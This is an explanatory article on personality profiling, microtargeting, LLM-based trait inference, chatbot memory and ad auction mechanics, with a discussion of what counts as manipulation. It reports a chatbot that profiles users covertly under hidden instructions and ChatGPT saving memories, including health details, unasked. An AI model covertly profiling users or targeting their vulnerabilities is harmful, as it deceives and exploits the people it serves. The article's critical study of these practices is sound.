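# Personality profiling and the tailoring or manipulation of information by algorithms

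## What it means to show different people different information

Websites and apps rarely show everybody the same thing. They record what each user does, use those records to estimate what the user is like, and choose advertisements, posts or search results to match. Personality profiling is the part of this practice that estimates psychological traits, such as sociability or a tendency to worry, as well as facts like age and address. Companies use it mostly to sell things and hold attention, while political campaigns use it to win or discourage votes. It can also steer people in ways they would resent if they understood them, which is why philosophers and lawyers study it as well as psychologists and computer scientists.

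During the 2024 US presidential election, Future Coalition PAC, a political spending group partly funded by Elon Musk, bought Snapchat advertisements that gave opposite accounts of Kamala Harris in different ZIP codes. In Michigan ZIP codes with many Muslim voters, the group presented Harris as a close friend of Israel who was beholden to her Jewish husband's beliefs. In Pennsylvania ZIP codes with many Jewish voters, it called her antisemitic and claimed that she supported denying Israel weapons. 404 Media, in *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting*, traced the campaign through targeting data that Snapchat publishes, and The Intercept (2024) also reported the Michigan targeting. IDJC, an institute at Syracuse University, found parallel messages about the Gaza war on Meta's platforms, apparently meant to reduce Harris's support among Arab and Muslim voters in one state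 and Jewish voters in the other.

### Four steps

Systems that do this work in four steps: profiling, selection, tailoring and learning from the response.

*Profiling* produces a profile, which is whatever a system stores or has learned about one person, as labels, numbers or text. The Snapchat campaign needed only an address. The PAC used the ZIP code as a stand-in for religion, so "Muslim" or "Jewish" was an *inferred trait*, one that the sender estimates and the person never stated. The guess must have been wrong for many residents. Other senders have far more data. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) lists how long people browse a site, where they are at the time, which advertisements they click and what they buy by card in physical shops.

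*Selection* covers two decisions that people often treat as one. *Targeting* is the sender's choice of who may receive a message, in this case the residents of certain ZIP codes. *Delivery* is the platform's automated choice of which of those people see it. The sender has much less control over delivery than over targeting.

*Tailoring* changes the content of a message to suit its recipient. The PAC tailored its messages by religious group. Messages can also be tailored to personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written iPhone advertisements that each appealed to a single trait, and asked participants how effective they found each one and what they would pay for the phone. *Microtargeting* aims tailored messages at narrow groups or individuals. It is judged against the *generic message*, a single text sent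 unchanged to everyone.

The last step is *learning from the response*. The platform records who clicked, bought or scrolled past, and its software uses this to adjust the profile, the selection or the wording. A common tool is the A/B test, which shows different versions to different groups of users and compares their reactions. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects one system to take over nearly all of this. In *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads That Are Directly Personalized*, 404 Media quoted him describing a system in which the advertiser supplies a business objective and a bank account, and the AI makes the advertisements, personalises them and finds the customers.

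Errors carry forward through these steps. Even a well-written message for introverts is wasted if the profile is wrong or the delivery software shows it to someone else.

### From psychographics to the Big Five

Sorting buyers by their psychology is older than the internet. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), Vance Packard accused the advertising industry of using psychoanalytic methods to exploit hidden weaknesses. In 1964 the social scientist Daniel Yankelovich argued that marketers needed to know more than buyers' sex, age and education. Around the same time, the market researcher Emanuel Demby began to use the word *psychographics* for differences in attitudes and values within a demographic group. In the 1970s Arnold Mitchell and others at the Stanford Research Institute developed VALS (Values, Attitudes and Lifestyles), which now sorts American adults into eight types. These methods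 depended on surveys, so researchers could directly sort only the people they had questioned and had to extrapolate to everybody else.

Much of the research on personality-matched messages uses another scheme, the *Big Five*, which rates a person on five scales instead of assigning them a type. Openness is an appetite for new experiences. Conscientiousness is a preference for order, habit and planning. Extraversion is sociability, agreeableness is a readiness to put other people's needs first, and neuroticism is a tendency to worry. These definitions follow a 2016 sales talk by Alexander Nix, then head of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, as quoted by Susser and colleagues.

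A questionnaire measures a trait by asking people how far they agree with short statements about themselves, typically on a five-point scale. The researcher reverses the scores for statements worded the opposite way, then averages all the scores. The average means little without other people's averages for comparison. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) asked participants eight questions on extraversion, then told them how many of 100 random people were more extraverted than they were and how many were less. They also told each participant either "You are extraverted" or "You are introverted". Two people just either side of the dividing line get opposite labels even though they barely differ, which is a problem for any system that sorts its users into types.

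### How to read the numbers

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 700 experimental studies in which tailoring had an average effect of about *r* = 0.20 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The correlation *r* measures how closely two things move together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), with negative values when one rises as the other falls. An effect of 0.20 is real but falls far short of control over anybody. In an experiment with two groups of equal size and a bell-shaped spread of results, it means that about 58 of every 100 people who got the tailored message land in the upper half of the results, compared with about 42 of every 100 who did not.

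The gap between 58% and 42% is 16 *percentage points*. The distinction between percentage points and percent matters most when the starting figure is small. If 0.2% of viewers click on a generic advertisement and 0.3% click on a tailored one, the tailored one's click rate is 0.1 percentage points higher. It is equally accurate, but sounds more impressive, to say that the rate is 50% higher.

Correlation alone does not establish cause. People who saw an advertisement for running shoes may buy more running shoes simply because the platform showed it to runners. In a *randomised experiment*, the researcher assigns messages by lot, so the groups should be alike in everything else, and any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the message. A platform's own A/B test is often not a randomised experiment. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (Braun, 2024) explains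 that the platform picks different users for each advertisement according to the advertisement's content. The test therefore compares one advertisement and its audience with another advertisement and a different audience, and nobody can afterwards separate the effect of the advertisement from the effect of the audience.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A message can be effective without being objectionable. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a familiar distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them. Susser and colleagues think deception is only one of several tools of manipulation. In their example, a car-dealership manager wants her sales team to work late. She could argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late hours mean more commission,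 or she could offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion because they appeal openly to the staff's own judgement. Threatening their jobs would be coercion because it leaves them no acceptable alternative, though they would still know exactly what is happening and why they comply.

On this account, manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision in a way that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It need not involve a lie, or even harm. Suppose your friends secretly agree to post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing you will see them and skip an evening's drinking that you yourself think unwise. They have manipulated you. If they instead openly paraded martinis in front of you when you ought not to drink, that would not be manipulation, because the influence would not be hidden. Only the hiddenness is strictly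 necessary, but Susser and colleagues add that manipulative practices are typically targeted and typically exploit a *vulnerability*, a lasting or passing condition that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks, for example, whether a government that orders graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because an ordinary smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there. In their view, an influence is hidden when it defeats such ordinary assumptions, as the warnings would if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print them in order to drive smokers to drink. The Harris advertisements look manipulative by that test, even though everybody could see they were political advertising. A reader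 in Michigan would normally assume that the sender meant the message, but the sender was telling people in Pennsylvania the opposite, and neither audience was likely to see the other's version.

Another objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is harder to answer. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, though these are difficult to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows about the guilt trip either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it and has merely acted on bad reasons. This reply saves the definition but departs somewhat from ordinary usage.

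The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several competing definitions of manipulation. Joel Rudinow (1978) argues that a manipulator works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, whether openly or not. Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this definition would cover subliminal messages, if they worked as films portray them, but almost nothing on an ordinary phone screen. If it includes any non-rational influence, it also covers dressing up for a job interview. Michael Klenk (2022) instead counts influence as manipulative when the influencer does not care whether the method reveals any reason to act.

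Two versions of a burglar alarm advertisement illustrate where these accounts differ. Both are worded to frighten people whose profiles mark them as worriers, but only one has a clear label stating that software chose and worded it for anxious people.

| Account | Labelled version | Unlabelled version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation: the recipient knows how the advertisement works and can discount it | Manipulation of a serious kind: hidden, targeted and aimed at a vulnerability |
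| Playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | Manipulation: the label leaves the fear in place | Manipulation |
| Bypassing reason, strict reading | Not manipulation: the recipient still thinks about whether to buy | Not manipulation, for the same reason |
| Bypassing reason, loose reading | Manipulation, because it works through fear | Manipulation |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Depends on whether the advertiser cared about giving real reasons, such as local burglary figures | The same |

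When the targeted trait is harmless, the two definitions disagree in the opposite direction. An unlabelled phone advertisement with a party scene, shown only to extraverts, appeals to a taste rather than a weakness. Rudinow's definition would not count it as manipulation if it contained no deception. Susser and colleagues' definition would, if the advertiser meant to conceal the matching. Relying on concealment alone therefore classes a lot of innocuous advertising as manipulation, while relying on weakness alone makes disclosure irrelevant. A workable definition for online systems has to leave room for both: manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often covertly.

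Carrella and colleagues tested whether a warning label makes tailored political advertisements less persuasive. They ran three experiments, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, using the text of real political advertisements from Facebook in the UK. Each participant read five advertisements that did not match their level of openness and ten that did. Five of the matched ones came with a popup, which in the later experiments began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you." Participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference, although the experiments were large enough to detect a 5% drop. The researchers measured ratings rather than votes, recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, and compared matched texts with mismatched ones rather than with a generic message. Even so, the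 result casts doubt on disclosure as a protection. On the hidden-influence account, the popup removes much of what makes the tailoring manipulative, but it did not make the advertisements meaningfully less persuasive.

### The same machinery for different ends

In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz and colleagues (2017) wrote that their method could help people make better decisions and live healthier lives, or could covertly exploit weaknesses in their character and lead them to act against their own interest. The software needs very little change to go from one use to the other.

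Uber, the ride-hailing company, has sent its drivers messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" to keep them on the road. Susser and colleagues judge that this is pressure but not manipulation, because drivers can see what the company is doing and the message is not closely targeted. Manipulation becomes a concern in a version they imagine, where the goals track a driver's bills as they come due without the driver knowing. That version uses the same app and notifications, with one more fact in the driver's profile. A budgeting service could use the same fact, with the driver's agreement, to warn against an expensive loan. These uses differ in the sender's goal, how open the sender is about it, and whether the result serves the recipient. Inspecting the profiling or delivery code would not settle any of these.

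The goal is especially hard to identify when a system learns from responses. Software that tries out many notifications and keeps whichever one raises sales may settle on wording that exploits people's anxiety, without anyone at the company choosing it or noticing. Susser and colleagues require intent, so on their definition this would not be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways to treat such cases: drop the requirement of intent, speak of "manipulation-like" influence, or hold that the system manipulates because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it. The last option fits these systems best, since somebody decides what the software should maximise even when nobody picks the message.

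## How personality is inferred from what people do and write

Nobody can observe extraversion or neuroticism directly. Questionnaires rely on people to describe themselves. A profiling system has to estimate their answers using other traces, such as the pages they like or the messages they type. Psychologists worked out how to do this on a large scale with Facebook Likes in the early 2010s. Language models have since made it possible to skip the most laborious step, collecting thousands of completed questionnaires to train on.

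### Learning from Facebook Likes

Much of the early research used data from myPersonality, a Facebook application that ran from 2007 to 2012. It gave users a real personality test with immediate feedback and let them donate their profile information to research (Peters and Matz, 2023, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*). Researchers therefore had both behavioural records and questionnaire scores for the same people.

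In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Likes of about 58,000 Americans. They started with a table with a row for each user and a column for each of roughly 56,000 pages. A cell held 1 if the user had liked the page and 0 otherwise, and nearly every cell was 0.

The table had almost as many columns as people, so a statistical model could fit it perfectly by coincidence and then fail on anybody new. The researchers therefore compressed it with singular value decomposition, which finds pages the same people tend to like and replaces them with a smaller number of dimensions. If fans of one science-fiction series usually like several others, a single dimension can hold most of the information in the columns for all of them. The technique finds these groupings without anyone naming them. The compression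 reduced each user's data from 56,000 numbers to 100.

The last step was linear regression, which predicts a trait score as a weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Here the x's are the user's positions on the 100 dimensions and the b's are the weights. The researchers chose the weights whose predictions came closest to the questionnaire scores of nine tenths of the users, then used them to predict the scores of the remaining tenth. They repeated this until every user had been in the held-out group once. Anyone with the finished weights can score a new person from Likes alone.

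The predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at *r* = 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for the other three traits. Sexual orientation and political party were easier to predict. When given a randomly chosen gay man and straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, and it did the same for a Democrat and a Republican 85% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked a page explicitly about being gay, so the model must have relied mostly on less obvious Likes. One of the best predictors of a high intelligence score was a Like for curly fries. A company can use such a link without understanding it, but the link may disappear when tastes change.

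Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a similar model with people's Facebook friends, who filled in a ten-question form about them. The model's judgments had an average correlation of 0.56 with the self-reports, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments. The model needed about 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because the researchers had fitted it to self-reports, while the friends gave their own opinion. A friend who saw someone more clearly than that person saw themselves would have scored lower as a result.

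### From a correlation to errors about individuals

A correlation describes a group. To see how often a profile would be wrong about one person, suppose a system sorts everybody into "above the median" and "below the median" on some trait. If the estimates and the true scores are normally distributed together, the share of people on the correct side is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Two such measures behave like the positions of a point in a perfectly round cloud, read off along two lines that cross at an angle θ, where cos θ = *r*. The measures disagree about which side of the median the point is on only if it lies in one of two wedges, each with angle θ. Together the wedges take up θ/π of the circle. The rest of the circle is 1 − arccos(*r*)/π, which is the same as the formula above.

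A correlation of zero gives 50% accuracy, the same as tossing a coin. At *r* = 0.3 the system labels about 60% of people correctly, and at *r* = 0.5 about 67%. Even the correlation of 0.56 that Youyou and colleagues reported gives only 69%, so nearly one person in three gets the wrong label.

An advertiser looking for anxious people, however, does not have to label everybody and can pick only the tenth of users with the highest estimated neuroticism. At *r* = 0.3, about 71% of them would be above the median for neuroticism, and about 22% would belong to the most neurotic tenth of the population, compared with 10% of a random selection. A profile that is a poor basis for judging a job applicant can therefore still be useful to an advertiser, who loses very little on each wrong guess.

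### Language models that need no scored examples

A large language model can attempt the same task from a plain instruction, because its training text contains a great deal about how different people talk. Researchers call this *zero-shot* inference because the model gets no examples of people with known scores. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 myPersonality users, in batches of 20. They asked the models three times to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, then averaged the answers. The correlation with questionnaire scores averaged 0.29, fairly close to the 0.37 average of an earlier system that other researchers had trained specifically for the task.

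*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the personality of 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two years of their posts. The correlation between the models' combined estimates and the users' own answers ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The two models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the users' answers. For extraversion, the correlation between the models reached 0.83, while the correlation with the users' answers was 0.27.

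Personality estimates based on interviews can also be consistent without being accurate. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three models on 518 people who had talked about recent emotional and social experiences. One model gave very similar scores each time it repeated the task. But the highest correlation was only 0.25 for any trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for any single questionnaire item ("tends to be lazy"). For "is outgoing, sociable", all three models' estimates had a slight negative correlation. A company that checked its profiles by running the software twice, or by comparing two models, could easily mistake a shared stereotype for an accurate reading.

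Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, report much better results. They gave seven commercial models spoken streams of thought or short daily video diaries from a little over 160 people. The models' ratings matched people's self-ratings at least as well as other people's ratings usually do, and averaging the seven models worked best. In its announcement of the findings, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan suggests that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do, but concedes that the study did not compare the two directly.

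*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment by Derner and colleagues in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four short letters, such as a complaint and an apology. The participants' partners and two outside raters all judged their personalities more accurately than GPT-4, which rated people "high" far too often. Di Cursi and colleagues also tested five models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, and found none consistently reliable without training.

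### Inference from chatbot conversations

Conversations with chatbots are a newer source and often more intimate than public posts. Researchers at ETH Zurich persuaded 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain to share their chat histories and take a personality test, according to Euronews' *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026). Their study, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), covers 62,090 chats. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort users into three classes on each trait, and it did better than chance in several cases. The clearest example was extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% better than the baseline. This gain is relative, so if the baseline were one correct answer in three, the model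 would be right 48% of the time.

A chatbot's instructions greatly affect how well it can infer a user's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), Peters and colleagues recruited 600 Americans to talk to a chatbot built on GPT-4. When they told it to act as an ordinary helpful assistant, its later estimates of users' traits had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the users' questionnaires. The correlation was 0.22 when they told it to hold a natural conversation, and 0.44 when they told it to find out about the user's personality. Participants found the probing version just as natural and pleasant as the conversational one. A company could therefore make a chatbot much better at profiling users by changing its hidden instructions, and users might not notice from the tone of the conversation.

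Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, took the guided approach further with a chatbot that held 20 short conversations with each participant, on questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, but these figures are imprecise because the study had only 33 participants. Participants rated the accuracy of both the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are limited evidence of accuracy, because people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves.

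The table converts the zero-shot results with the arcsine formula.

| Study | What the model read | Correlation with self-reports | People on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook posts | 0.29 on average | 59% |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook posts | 0.18 to 0.31 | 56% to 60% |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | Interviews | 0.25 at best | 58% at best |
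| Peters and colleagues | Chats with an ordinary assistant | 0.12 on average | 54% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chats meant to bring out personality | 0.44 on average | 65% |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |

### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from the kind of text. A diary entry about an argument reveals much more about how sociable someone is than a request for a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula. The researchers also instructed the models differently. Wright and colleagues had several models answer personality questions as if they were the person speaking, then averaged the results, while Zhu and colleagues asked a single model directly for scores. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the method from the effect of the diaries.

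More text improves personality inference up to a point. In the 2025 interview study, extracts of about 100 tokens (word fragments) gave correlations below 0.06 for most traits, while 1,000-token extracts brought agreeableness and conscientiousness to about 0.2. Full transcripts did no better. Peters and Matz likewise found that most correlations came close to their maximum well before the 200th post.

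Training on scored examples can make a much larger difference. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same 518 interviews. GPT-5 mini, given only instructions, reached a correlation of at most 0.16, no better than the older models. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its correlation reached 0.72 for conscientiousness, which puts about three people in four on the correct side of the median, and 0.63 for agreeableness. The correlation for openness stayed slightly below zero. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised the models, and that zero-shot models did worst.

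The 0.72 figure calls for some caution. The interviews came from five earlier projects, with firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and the questions varied between projects. A transcript therefore reveals which group the speaker belongs to. If average conscientiousness differed between the groups, a model could score well by learning those averages without detecting anyone's personality. A simpler system predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 interviews (*r* = 0.58) than after training on all 414 (*r* = 0.48), which might happen if it had learned something coarse like group averages. Zhu and colleagues suggest that untuned settings may partly explain the drop. A test within a single group would help show whether the models detect individual differences.

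The questionnaires used to judge these estimates are also imperfect. The interview studies used one with only two questions per trait, and the two answers often disagreed. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. If alpha is a fair guide to the reliability of the scores, even a flawless estimate of openness could correlate with them at only √0.43, or about 0.66. This noise makes a good model look mediocre, but it cannot explain results at or below zero. Longer questionnaires, such as the 100-question version that Peters and Matz used, reduce the noise but still record only how people see themselves. Somebody who thinks of themselves as easy-going may seem tense to everyone else, and a model that rated them as tense would be counted as wrong.

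Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, had the model give a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each estimate. The scores were a poor guide to which estimates were right, and the model was bad at recognising when a text gave too little information to judge. A sender who acted only on the profiles with high confidence scores would therefore not have reliably avoided mistaken ones.

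### Health, religion and other sensitive facts

Personality is one of the harder things to infer about a person. Their country, illness or state of mind may be easier to detect from their writing, and any of these can be more useful than a trait score to someone looking for a vulnerability.

Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 people to record themselves talking for about a minute a day about that day's most significant event, usually for two weeks. Six language models rated the transcripts for five broad kinds of psychological difficulty, such as anxiety and low mood, withdrawal from other people, and impulsiveness. The combined ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the participants' own reports, rising to 0.61 for negative emotion, and every rating was also related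 to clinicians' findings from interviews. The models could also follow changes in how a person was doing from one day to the next, with an average correlation of 0.28. This last result may matter most for manipulation, because a fixed personality profile would miss a passing vulnerability such as a bad day. However, the participants had been asked how they felt, and ordinary chats will often contain less to go on.

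*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used text from ordinary use, the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then asked an open language model, Llama 3.3, to infer users' country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They measured its success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many members of a category the model finds with how often it is right when it names that category. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For most users whose country or gender it inferred correctly, the first tenth of their history was enough.

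Country was easy to infer in some cases, since writing in Portuguese identifies most of the Brazilians. Llama tended to take technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it correctly identified only half of the 360 women. It labelled many Nigerians and Pakistanis as American or British because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. A woman who writes software in Lagos may therefore keep her privacy by accident, but every later decision that relies on the profile will use wrong information about her.

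For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT logs gave the best estimates of age, education and voting preference, although the score for voting was only 0.52. YouTube searches were best for religion, at 0.83, and Google searches for income, at 0.62. A company that holds several of these records can use whichever best predicts the attribute it wants to know.

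### Profiles kept as sentences

All these methods treat a profile as a label or a number, but chatbots with a memory feature keep profiles made of short statements in ordinary language. ChatGPT selects information from a conversation for later use, saves it as a sentence about the user with an internal tool, and can draw on that sentence in future conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied these records from 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it.

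The researchers found 2,050 memory entries, spread over 65 of the 80 users. In 96% of cases they detected no request from the user to remember anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests in other wording, but that can't explain such a large imbalance. By their count, 52% of the entries contained psychological information, which includes wishes, plans and knowledge as well as emotions. Some entries are much more intimate than a plan, such as a note that a user fears failure, particularly over major career decisions.

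OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information such as health or religion unless the user asks, but Dash and colleagues found health information in ChatGPT's memories of 35% of participants. The 35% is approximate because they used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 74% of the time. Users can read and delete these memories, which is more than most advertising systems allow.

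Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries came directly from what the user had said. A system that has stored "afraid of failing at major career decisions" does not need to estimate neuroticism with an accuracy of *r* = 0.3, because the user has already described the fear and what triggers it. Weak results for trait inference are therefore a poor guide to how much information a chatbot has about the people who confide in it.

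### From five traits to many

A short personality profile can also serve as the starting point for a longer one. In *From five dimensions to many*, a 2025 paper that Matšenas and colleagues summarise, Liu, Lu and colleagues gave language models the Big Five questionnaire answers of 816 people and asked the models to answer nine other psychological questionnaires as each person would. They then calculated how strongly the scales correlated with one another in the simulated answers and in the real ones. The two sets of correlations matched closely, with one accounting for more than 89% of the variation in the other (R² > 0.89). The models performed nearly as well as algorithms trained directly on the data.

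The 89% figure describes how traits go together in a population, for example how strongly anxious people tend to be pessimistic, and not how accurately a model can describe one person. The models also started from real questionnaire answers, which a company working from posts or chats would not have. Suppose the company's estimate of neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with the truth, and neuroticism correlates at 0.5 with pessimism. If the estimate is connected to pessimism only through neuroticism, its correlation with pessimism is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which puts about 55% of people on the correct side of the median. The company could infer dozens of further traits this way, but all of them would depend on the same weak estimate.

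## How ranking and advertising systems decide who sees what

A platform that sells advertising earns money when people click and buy, and it can predict those actions directly from their past behavior, without estimating whether they are anxious or outgoing. Predictions based on an estimated trait can be very weak. If neuroticism correlates at 0.2 with buying a burglar alarm, an estimate that correlates at 0.3 with neuroticism would, through that trait alone, correlate with the purchase at only 0.06, which is nearly useless. A record of who has been looking at locks and security cameras will probably predict the purchase much better, and the platform may well already have one.

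### From a history to a list of numbers

These systems represent each user by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model learns from data, without anyone deciding what each number means. The 100 dimensions that Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel extracted from Facebook Likes were an early example. Newer systems usually learn the numbers by predicting what a user will do, such as whether they will click on an advertisement, and then changing the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many corrections, users who behave alike have similar lists.

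A toy version needs only two numbers per list. Say one user's list is (0.9, −0.4), another's is (0.1, 0.8), and an advertisement for tents has (1, −0.5). The system multiplies the user's list by the advertisement's, entry by entry, and adds the results. The first user scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and the second scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. A standard formula turns a score *s* into a probability:

chance of a response = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − *s*))

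The 5 is there because most people ignore most advertisements, and a real system would learn that number too. The first user's chance is about 2% and the second's is about 0.5%.

Production systems are far more elaborate. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that works in two stages. In the first, a large model runs in the background and turns thousands of a user's past clicks, views and purchases into a stored embedding, without reference to any particular advertisement. The second stage runs when the user opens the app and has to finish almost instantly. It combines the stored embedding with the user's latest activity and with each candidate advertisement. The same past action can carry different weight for different advertisements, so looking at a tent last week might count heavily for camping gear and hardly at all for perfume. Meta found that a mixture of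 views, clicks and purchases gave better predictions than any single kind of action.

Even the faster stage cannot score every advertisement on the platform. A system called Andromeda first cuts tens of millions of candidates to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). It sorts the advertisements into a layered index and examines only the branches that look promising for that user. An advertisement cut at this point never reaches the more careful models, however much the advertiser would have paid.

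Feeds rank posts in much the same way, but without bids. A typical feed predicts the chance of several reactions to each post and adds these up using weights the company chooses. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, a post with a 2% chance of a comment and a 5% chance of a like scores 0.15. It ranks above a post with a 1% chance of a comment and a 9% chance of a like, which scores 0.14, even though people are more likely to react to the second post. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, several models work together to rank posts from a user's friends and the pages the user follows, and both the models and their inputs change frequently. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a similar process for picking posts from pages and groups the user may not follow.

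### The advertising auction

When there is space for an advertisement, Meta's software gathers the ones whose senders included that user in their audience and holds an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as visiting a website or installing an app. According to Instagram, the quality score reflects feedback from people who view or hide the advertisement, as well as faults such as sensational wording. The advertisement with the highest total wins, so the highest bidder does not always win.

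If quality is zero for the two users above, an advertiser who bids $10 has a total value of 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 for the first user and 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 for the second. A rival's ad has a total value of 0.10 for both. The first user sees the advertiser's ad and the second sees the rival's, although the advertiser targeted both. To also win the second user, the advertiser would have to bid more than $20 or, at the same bid, have a quality score above 0.05.

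Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for each person on their behalf. Imana and colleagues note that Meta does not report the individual bids, action rates or quality scores to advertisers. Other companies use similar rules. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and quality as the factors that determine how advertisements rank on other companies' websites.

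The formula does not include personality. But if extraverts respond more often to a phone advertisement with a party scene, their histories will tend to produce a higher estimated action rate, and the advertisement will win more of the auctions to reach them. The advertiser does not have to request extraverts, nor does Meta have to calculate anyone's extraversion, because the learned numbers can serve as a proxy for the trait. They can also serve as a proxy for a vulnerability. If people who are short of money respond more often to loan advertisements, lenders will win more of the auctions to reach them.

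The advertiser also benefits from the profile without seeing it. Instagram tells users that Meta does not sell their information to advertisers. Even if this is true, it does not protect users here, because the advertiser buys the result of the prediction and does not need the data behind it. It is harder to say how closely Meta's embeddings track a given trait, because outsiders cannot inspect them and a company that already predicts purchases has little reason to check how well they measure neuroticism.

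### Lookalike audiences

An advertiser can also give Meta examples of the people it wants to reach, such as a list of customers' email addresses or a record of who visited its website. Meta can then show advertisements to those people (a *custom audience*) or to others who resemble them (a *lookalike audience*).

Embeddings make the second task straightforward. One method is to average the customers' lists of numbers and pick the users whose own lists are closest to the average. If two customers are at (0.9, −0.4) and (0.7, −0.6), the average is (0.8, −0.5). A stranger at (0.8, −0.3) is close enough to join the audience, but someone at (0.1, 0.8) is not. Another method is to train a model to distinguish customers from everyone else, then pick the non-customers it scores as most similar to customers.

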